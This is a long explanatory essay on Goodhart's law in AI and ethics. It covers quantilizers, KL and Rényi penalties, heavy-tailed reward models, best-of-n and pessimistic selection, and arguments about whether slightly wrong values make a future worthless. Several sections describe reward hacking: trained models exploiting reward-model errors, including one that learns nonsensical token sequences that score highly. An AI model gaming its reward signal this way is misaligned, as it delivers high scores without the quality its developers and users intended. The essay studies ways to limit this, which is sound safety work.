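In 2016, Jessica Taylor presented the quantilizer, a rule for a chooser who knows almost nothing about the proxy's errors. It ranks possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of an ordinary distribution, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer. The system might reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If people would hardly ever do this, a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it either.

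Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. A quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected cost.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% can therefore raise the expected harm at most tenfold, and one that picks from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. This holds for every such harm, including those nobody has thought of. If ordinary behaviour leads to a disaster once in a million times, picking from the top 1% leads to it at most once in 10,000 times, while always taking the highest-scoring action could lead to it every time.

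Limiting the loss this way also lowers the proxy score. Suppose proxy scores are standard normal, and the proxy never underrates an action but overrates ordinary actions by 0.01 units on average. The table shows the lowest possible average true value for each q.

| Top fraction (q) | Average proxy score | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
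| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is strongest when q is about 2.6%. If the average overestimate were ten times smaller, the best q would be about 0.3%. The chooser therefore needs to know the average overestimate in ordinary cases, and rare errors can make up most of it. A one-in-a-million chance of an overestimate of 10,000 units adds 0.01 to the average, yet a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions would have a 99% chance of containing no such error.

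The true value can be much higher than the guarantee, but with some proxies the average error reaches its limit. In the example of the mistyped digit, the average error is 0.01 across all candidates and 1 among the top 1%, exactly 100 times as much, because practically every candidate with the error is in that group. Even so, a random pick from the top 1% has an average true value of 2.4, one unit more than the top scorer among 1,000.

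Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy of its kind. The argument in *when to use quantilization* starts with a limit t on how many times more likely any action may become, because all the harm might come from the action whose probability rose by the largest factor. Quantilizing gets the highest proxy score under that limit by giving the top actions t times their ordinary probability and the rest none. According to *explained simply quantilizers*, someone who knows only that ordinary behaviour has limited expected harm therefore can't do better than quantilizing.

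According to that discussion, best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. The winner's density, nuⁿ⁻¹, is never more than n, so best-of-100 has the same limit on loss as picking from the top 1%. For a normal proxy, however, best-of-100 reaches an average score of 2.51, compared with 2.67 for picking from the top 1%.

MIRI acknowledges that the quantilizer result depends heavily on the ordinary distribution. If ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, a hundred times its expected harm may be unacceptable, and in a new situation there may be no ordinary behaviour to copy. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system makes ten successive choices, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the ordinary distribution. Ranking whole plans and picking once from the top 10% keeps the factor at ten, but requires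 an ordinary distribution of whole plans.

### What a KL penalty allows

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

average proxy score − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Unlike a quantilizer, this puts no limit on how much more likely a single output can become. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the proxy score has a heavy tail, some models reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

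For example, suppose the original model's output scores above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. A modified model scores above t with probability 10/t, but keeps the same relative probabilities among the outputs above t and among the rest. Outputs above t score 1.5t on average, so the modification raises the average over all outputs by about 15, whatever t is.

| Threshold (t) | New share of outputs above t | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
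|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

As the threshold rises, the changed model differs from the original less and less often. The KL divergence goes to zero because its logarithm grows too slowly here to offset how rarely the extreme outputs appear.

If the true value has a light tail, training makes the model's score much higher but hardly changes its average true value. For a standard normal true value, a KL divergence of d can raise or lower the average by at most √(2d), whether or not the error is independent of the true value. This limit is 0.55 in the second row of the table and 0.02 in the third.

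The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the proxy score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit during training, in which case true value might rise too. The paper predicts worse results when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed level. Under such a cap, once the average score is large, even higher scores on a system's rare, extreme outputs can make up for a loss of quality in its normal ones.

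The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no maximum, then the average true value rises without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β). Since U is the true value V plus the error X, this weights V by exp(V/β) and X by exp(X/β) separately, so a weaker penalty always favours higher true values. For example, if V is standard normal, its average becomes 1/β.

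The theorem is too broad because the paper counts exponential tails as light. If the error X is exponential with a mean of 1, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, and no best policy exists. The argument works if both tails shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can create a new error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading system. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a system whose reward has upper and lower limits would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

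### The tails of real reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports tests of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models work with). Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a language model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts were both roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

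Random samples contain little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. But the language model was so unlikely to write it that using it in just 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose among more than a million ordinary answers and raise the score much more.

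This is good evidence that a KL penalty was not masking a catastrophic failure in these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed score also only suggests that the error is light-tailed, and even a light-tailed error can do harm if it depends on the true value.

### Does best-of-n avoid the severe form?

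Best-of-n needs a much larger KL divergence to exploit a heavy tail than the models in the table do. The model in the second row makes outputs above 1,000 ten million times as likely with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Best-of-n would need at least ten million candidates to do the same, which amounts to a KL divergence of about 15 nats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a limit on how fast the winner's score can grow. They assume that the chance of a score beyond t in either direction is at most

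2 exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some positive K and θ. A θ of 2 corresponds to a normal tail and a θ below 1 allows a heavy one, although power laws such as 1/t³ are too heavy to qualify. The winner's average proxy score then grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). If θ is 1/2, going from 1,000 candidates to a million can raise this limit about fourfold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under these conditions.

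The theorem limits the proxy score, but not the loss of true value. If the true value is normal and an independent error has a tail that falls as exp(−√x), the proxy meets the theorem's condition. The earlier theorem on subexponential errors also applies, so the selected sample's average true value still returns to the population average as n grows. Best-of-n avoids a very large rise in the proxy score at almost no KL divergence, but very hard selection may still fail to improve true value.

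For training, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors by which outputs have become more likely. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the factors themselves and then takes the logarithm, so a rare output with an enormous factor counts for much more. In the table above, the Rényi divergence rises from 9.2 to 18.4 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

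They tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They then evaluated the trained model with a larger reward model that was not used in training. Under a KL penalty, the larger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and then levelled off. The results were similar in another test, in which a model learned to produce nonsensical token sequences that exploit weaknesses in a reward model.

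The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the penalty's type and its strength. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were also stricter. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. The judge was only a second proxy and may share errors with the first.

### Pessimistic selection

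Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a penalty closely related to order-2 Rényi divergence when selecting among finished answers, without any training. Their rule gives an answer with proxy score U a probability proportional to

(its ordinary probability) × (U − λ),

and rejects answers that score below the cut-off λ. The chooser sets a caution parameter β, and the rule finds the λ at which the average of (U − λ)/β over all candidates is 1, counting rejected answers as zero. It then goes through a second batch of candidates and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. A smaller β raises the cut-off and makes the selection stricter.

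The five-output model from the previous section shows the effect. Under best-of-n, the average true value peaked at 0.68 with eight candidates and fell to 0.10 with 1,000. The pessimistic rule gives the following averages with plenty of candidates.

| Caution (β) | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.075 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 |

Each of these values stays the same as the chooser draws more candidates. In best-of-n, n determines both the amount of computation and the strictness of selection. The pessimistic rule separates the two, but it can still do harm if β is too small.

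The guarantees in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* use the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers, ε². Squared error is never negative, so the argument for quantilizers applies to it too, and best-of-n can multiply it by at most n. The winner's typical error is therefore at most √n × ε. A larger n makes the pool more likely to contain an excellent answer, but it also raises this limit. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from an ideal policy shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the pessimistic rule's limit shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, these limits are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants and logarithmic factors. No method that only draws and scores answers can guarantee a better rate than the pessimistic rule's.

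Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and the coverage, which measures how much more often an ideal policy would give its answers than the original model does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both may be unknown. They ran experiments on tasks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, accuracy under best-of-n eventually fell, while accuracy under their rule rose and then stayed nearly level. Good results still depended on the choice of β.

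### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this rule is too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. To set the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the penalty grows with the error.

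They trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it there and on two other sets of reasoning problems, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Task | Reward model only | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
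| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, but on the two that the network hadn't trained on, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar answer. Much of the improvement there may therefore reflect how poor this reward model was. With a better one, ignoring the score would discard useful information. The method also assumes that the answers the reward model overrates are unfamiliar, so it wouldn't penalize a wrong answer in a familiar style.

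### Adapting to the observed tail

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the level of caution for each prompt. It uses "heavy tail" in a different sense from the rest of the literature discussed here. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to the maximum. The paper models the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). If κ is 2, about 32% of answers score above 0.9, and if κ is 0.5, only 1% do.

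They compare an upper limit on the loss for two ways of weighting answers. Exponential weighting, which corresponds to a KL penalty, favours the highest scores more strongly than the linear weighting that Huang and colleagues use. When high scores are rare, exponential weighting has the advantage because it is better at finding them. When many answers score near the maximum, moving from a good score to the very best adds little, so the more cautious linear weighting gives up less and the risk of exploiting errors matters more.

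Best-of-Tails estimates κ from the highest scores with a standard formula called the Hill estimator. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant, which the researchers set to the median κ across prompts. An α near 1 gives exponential weighting and an α near 2 gives linear weighting. A prompt with the median κ gets an α of 1.5, halfway between the two.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n typically improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later decline. It gave similar results on a test of human preferences, although that test used another reward model's score as the true value.

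Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates. It uses only about the top √n scores, or eight out of 64. Their formula for α is a rule of thumb that adjusts α in the direction their theory recommends, but it may not be the best formula.

A more basic difficulty is that κ describes the proxy scores, not their errors. Many scores will be near the maximum if a question is so easy that the language model nearly always answers it correctly, or if the reward model gives high scores to a common mistake. Best-of-Tails would use about the same level of caution in both cases, although only the second needs it. Telling them apart requires checking whether the high-scoring answers are correct.

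## Do human values that agree in ordinary cases diverge in extreme ones?

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Lewis's statistical idea to ethics in 2018, starting with surveys of happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries rank highest. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia scores very well on low rates of depression. Happiness still seems to be a real concept, because everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander argues that the word covers several correlated things, and that children learn it from cases in which those things all agree.

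Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts from the same examples, so that one thinks Finland is happier than Costa Rica and the other thinks the reverse. Alexander suggests that they might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice the difference. People mostly compare cases that are far apart, so they could agree this often even if their concepts had a correlation of only 0.9. Under the normal model, they would then agree about 99.9% of the time on countries that one of them places 2.1 standard deviations apart, while disagreeing on one random pair in seven. To agree on 99.9% of random pairs, they would need a correlation of 0.999995, and they would then disagree about almost nothing, even among the happiest countries.

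The survey results are weaker evidence than they look. Among 100 countries, two measures with a correlation of 0.9 will have different countries in first place more than half the time, so different leaders are expected. The low scores of many African countries on the 0-to-10 question suggest that meaning and life satisfaction are only loosely related across countries, rather than closely related except at the top.

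### Moral theories outside familiar cases

Alexander's main interest is morality. Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce, deontologists by whether they follow moral rules, and many religious people by what God wants. All of them approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander thinks they agree because people built all these theories to fit the same everyday judgements. Lewis had offered a similar explanation in 2016, arguing that people reject theories that regularly contradict common moral intuitions, so the ones that survive resemble each other. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill compare this to fitting curves in an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Many curves can pass through the same few points and take very different values elsewhere.

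Alexander says that utilitarianism, taken far enough, would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean spending eternity singing in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

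These futures are caricatures, and Alexander doesn't derive them from the theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more careful example. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's well-being consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. This disagreement hardly matters in practice today, because money, health and education usually improve well-being on all three accounts. But a civilisation that could design new minds might create beings that feel constant bliss, have no friends and understand nothing. That could be close to the best possible future if well-being consists of pleasant experiences, but it could lose almost everything of value if well-being consists of a list of goods.

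Alexander says the divergence is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our own conception of it. In his view, anyone who believes in moral facts should just do what is right. That settles what they should aim at, but they still have to discover what is right, and would probably rely on the same everyday judgements to do so.

### Best by every standard

Lewis's 2016 essay applies this statistical point to arguments about charity. He imagines Oliver, who says that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis finds this suspicious because the best option by one standard is rarely also the best by another, even when the two are correlated. Trade-offs can make this overlap even less likely, as when elite athletes specialise in either running or throwing.

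How suspicious to be of a claim like Oliver's depends on the number of options and the correlation between the two standards. Suppose half of the people who might make such a claim would make it whether or not it were true, and the other half would make it only if it were true. With 1,000 options and a correlation of 0.5, the same option is best by both standards 4.4% of the time, and a claim that this has happened is right about 8% of the time. With 100 options and a correlation of 0.9, the claim is right about 65% of the time. Lewis accepts that Oliver could be both biased and right. He is more worried about people who change their minds about what matters most and then find new reasons to support the same charity.

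The claim that an option is best by one standard and good by others deserves much less suspicion than the claim that it is best by all of them. Lewis doubts that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but he finds it plausible that it is best for animals and generally good for the environment and health. He also thinks the best project by one standard will probably be pretty good by another, as the normal model predicts.

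Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion to MacAskill's essays, uses the idea in a similarly limited way. It treats the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is how good the future will be if we avoid it. It argues that the option that increases S the most is very unlikely to increase S × F the most, because "the tails come apart". MacAskill (2026) posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum in April.

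This use of the idea is fairly safe, because the options are actions people could take now and the argument doesn't depend on any relationship breaking down at the extreme. But "very unlikely" is right only if there are many options. If the options' effects on S and F are independent and equally variable on a logarithmic scale, S has a correlation of 0.71 with the product. If the effects are also normally distributed on that scale, the best of ten options for S would be the best overall a little under half the time.

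The statistical point also doesn't favour F over S. The supplement uses other arguments for that, including one about scale. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising S by one point. The supplement acknowledges that improving F may be much harder.

### A shortfall or a break?

A correlation describes a population, such as a set of countries or charities. Nobody has a list of possible futures with a probability for each, so the correlation between two moral views depends on which futures one counts, and it can change even if the views stay the same.

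Suppose two people both value W, which might be health and safety. They disagree about D, which the first person likes exactly as much as the second dislikes it. The first scores a future at W + D and the second at W − D. If W and D vary independently, with standard deviations w and d, the correlation between the two scores is

(w² − d²)/(w² + d²).

| Spread of D, relative to W | Correlation between the two views |
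|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.60 |

Most everyday choices affect health and safety far more than they affect D, so the two people nearly always agree. If a new technology makes D easy to change, they may come to disagree about most things.

This is an extremal break, which Alexander's train lines describe better than Lewis's ellipse does. Alexander wrote that people with an excellent grip still have pretty good arm strength, whereas a universe converted into blissful nervous tissue would be an abomination from a religious point of view, and certainly not the second-best outcome.

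If all possible futures came from one jointly normal population, the divergence would be modest. With a correlation of 0.9 between two people's values, choosing the future one person rates highest would give the other, on average, 90% of the gain they would get from their own best future. The correlation would have to be as low as 0.1 for them to lose 90% of that gain. So disagreement about which future is best doesn't by itself mean that one person's best future is bad for the other.

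Two people may be able to compromise even when one person's ideal future is worthless to the other. Suppose the first person values W + D, the second values W − D, and limited resources require W² + D² to be at most 1. The first person's ideal future has W and D both at 0.71, which scores 1.41 by the first standard and 0 by the second. But a future with W at 1 and D at 0 scores 1 for both people, or 71% of the most either could get. If D had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the first person's ideal would give the second 82% of the maximum possible under that limit.

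Alexander describes his own morality as an attempt to follow all the lines at once, and he expects to feel awful at the end of any of them. In this model, he would have a good option between them. Whether real futures include such an option depends on what people value and what technology makes possible, but the train map leaves one out by assumption.

### From slightly wrong values to a worthless future

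Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, goes further and argues that if AI systems come to control the future, it will contain almost nothing of worth unless their goals derive from human values in detail. He considers value fragile because losing just one of its several dimensions would destroy it. If boredom were lost, for instance, the future might consist of one ideal experience repeated forever.

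Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), looks for a formal argument for this claim and finds the closest match in extremal Goodhart. On this argument, slightly wrong values may track the true ones across familiar options but not across the much larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. An option's top score on the wrong values then gives no information about its true value, so we should expect it to be worth as much as a random option from that space. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing, so a future optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing too.

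Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks. Its conclusion matches catastrophic Goodhart, but the theorem behind that result requires independent, heavy-tailed error. The difference between two people's values is not random noise, so the theorem doesn't establish that this difference would have the same effect.

If two value systems differ by at most ε on every possible future, choosing the best future under one loses at most 2ε under the other, as with the uniformly accurate proxy described earlier. Slightly different values can therefore cause a large loss only if they are close on familiar cases but far apart on some others, and the optimiser can reach one of those others and selects it.

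Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, objects that examples like the loss of boredom are very particular kinds of small difference. The same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Yet machine learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. This is a good reason not to assume that a trained system is likely to make the worst errors we can imagine. It is less reassuring about strong optimisation, because a face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face.

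Carlsmith's main question is whether the fragility argument also applies between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living in simulated worlds, and Yudkowsky gives both as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They have much in common today, but if each could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which exact experience is best. Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that you shouldn't trust your future self, because your values might shift a little after you read a book.

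Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a far better future than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. One reply is that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough, since they share bodies, genes and cultures. He calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If the fragility argument fails when applied to differences between humans, something must limit it, and the same limit might protect us from some AI systems too.

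This seems to be the essay's most useful point. The argument as stated includes no measure of how different two sets of values are, so it can't explain why a stranger's values would be safe and an AI's would not. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about where their values diverge.

Carlsmith also observes that much of the danger depends on assuming a single agent with power over everything. People with different values already live together under checks and balances, and rarely find out what any one of them would do with unlimited power. A commenter adds that if sharing the world with agents whose values differ were bad in itself, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which he doubts. His objection counters a general fear of other values but doesn't address the case of one dominant agent, and Carlsmith notes that AI might upset the existing balance. Even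 a balance among many AI systems wouldn't help people much if none of those systems cared about them.

### How a small difference could cost most of the value

The normal model measures value in standard deviations, but how much value a shortfall loses depends on how steeply value rises near the top. With a million options and a correlation of 0.9, the average shortfall is 0.49 standard deviations. If value is proportional to standard deviations, this loses 10% of the gain. If each additional standard deviation multiplies value by 10, the option with the highest proxy score is typically worth about a third as much as the best option, and if it multiplies value by 100, about a tenth. The options rank in the same order in all three cases. A modest regressional shortfall can therefore lose most of the value even if the relation between proxy and value stays the same at the extremes.

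Moorhouse and MacAskill think value probably rises this steeply, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. They point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have heavy-tailed distributions. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the distributions are analogies and the survey relies on memory, and neither measures how much value a future civilisation could get from its resources.

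They also suggest that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that failing badly on one ruins the whole. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, while one at the 99.9th is worth 0.48. Only about one future in 64 is worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile. This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would reach half of the new 99.9th-percentile value. Some correlation is plausible, since a society wise enough to get one factor right might well do better on the others.

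When several ingredients are necessary, a mistake about their relative importance does much less damage than leaving one out. Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget between two goods, x and y, whose true weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The agent combines the goods in the right way but either reverses the weights or ignores y. The table shows how much of the maximum true value remains in each case.

| True value | Weights reversed | y ignored |
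|---|---|---|
| Additive: 0.4x + 0.6y | 67% | 67% |
| Diminishing returns: 0.4√x + 0.6√y | 92% | 55% |
| Both required: x^0.4 × y^0.6 | 92% | 0% |

With additive values, even a small error in the weights can make an agent spend its whole budget on the wrong good. The other two kinds of value make the agent spend on both goods, so it stays close to the best division unless its values omit one of them. Yudkowsky's examples all resemble the last column, in which a required ingredient is missing. Disagreements between people are often about weights, which may partly explain why Carlsmith's friends seem less dangerous than a paperclip maximiser.

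Diminishing returns also make sharing easier. Suppose two groups with completely different values split the universe's resources equally. If value is proportional to resources, each group gets half the value it would get from having them all. If value is instead r/(r + 0.01), where r is a group's share of all resources, each gets 99% of the maximum.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that diminishing returns make a near-best future easy to reach. If the upper limit on value applies to the whole universe, which may contain many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its returns hardly diminish. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny proportion of bad things can prevent a near-best future. In a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, one part in 10²² would be a whole star system of suffering. Subtracting the bad from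 the good before applying the limit avoids this problem, but they find that view implausible because a tiny change in the balance could then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

*No Easy Eutopia* concludes that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, which is a milder claim than Yudkowsky's. The paper defines value through gambles. If a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting a given future for certain, that future is worth less than half as much as the best one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, a perfect society that filled only our galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. It would still be wonderful for the people living in it. A future can therefore lose most of the possible value and still be very good, whereas Yudkowsky predicts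 one with almost nothing good in it.

### Knowing only that the values are wrong

*All I know is Goodhart* (2019) argues that suspecting one's values are slightly wrong is not in itself a reason to pursue them less hard. The true value is U − X, where U is the proxy and X is its error. If an error of −X is exactly as likely as an error of X, the two cancel out, and the expected true value of any plan equals its proxy score. The plan with the highest proxy score is then the best choice.

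Unlike the regressional model, this argument predicts no shortfall, but both lead to the same choice if the proxy is equally accurate for every option. The argument also applies to the two people who disagree about D. Someone who can't decide between their views can treat W as a proxy whose error is equally likely to be D or −D. Maximising W gives a score of 1 under either view, while picking one of the two views at random and maximising it gives an average score of 0.71 under the correct view.

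The second half of the post withdraws much of the reassurance given in the first. People who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe that maximising the proxy would do harm, which is a more specific belief than that the proxy has errors. In the post's example, a factory should make nails, but its proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The factory now makes 100 pieces, all of them nails, and maximising the proxy would produce a million pieces and no nails. The opposite error would be for those million pieces to have a true value of two million. If both errors were equally likely, the average true value would be a million, and maximising the proxy would look like an excellent plan. But nobody seriously thinks the factory's owner might value the pieces at two million.

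Knowing that full maximisation is worse than carrying on as before means knowing that the error rises by more than the proxy does:

X(maximum) − X(now) > U(maximum) − U(now).

The right-hand side can't be negative, so if an error satisfies this condition, the same error with the opposite sign doesn't. The errors therefore no longer cancel, and the plan with the highest proxy score is generally not the best one.

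Readers of *All I know is Goodhart* disputed how much this helps. One argued that it supplies only one bit of information, because it rules out one plan and the agent may find a very different one that scores almost as well and fails in some other way. Another gave an example in which the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and the two goods draw on a shared resource, so x + y can't exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x increases the true value from 22 to 30 and then lowers it to 20. If the shared limit were 12 instead, the true value would fall from the start. Fully maximising x does harm in both cases, but only someone who knows the limit can tell whether raising x would help at first.
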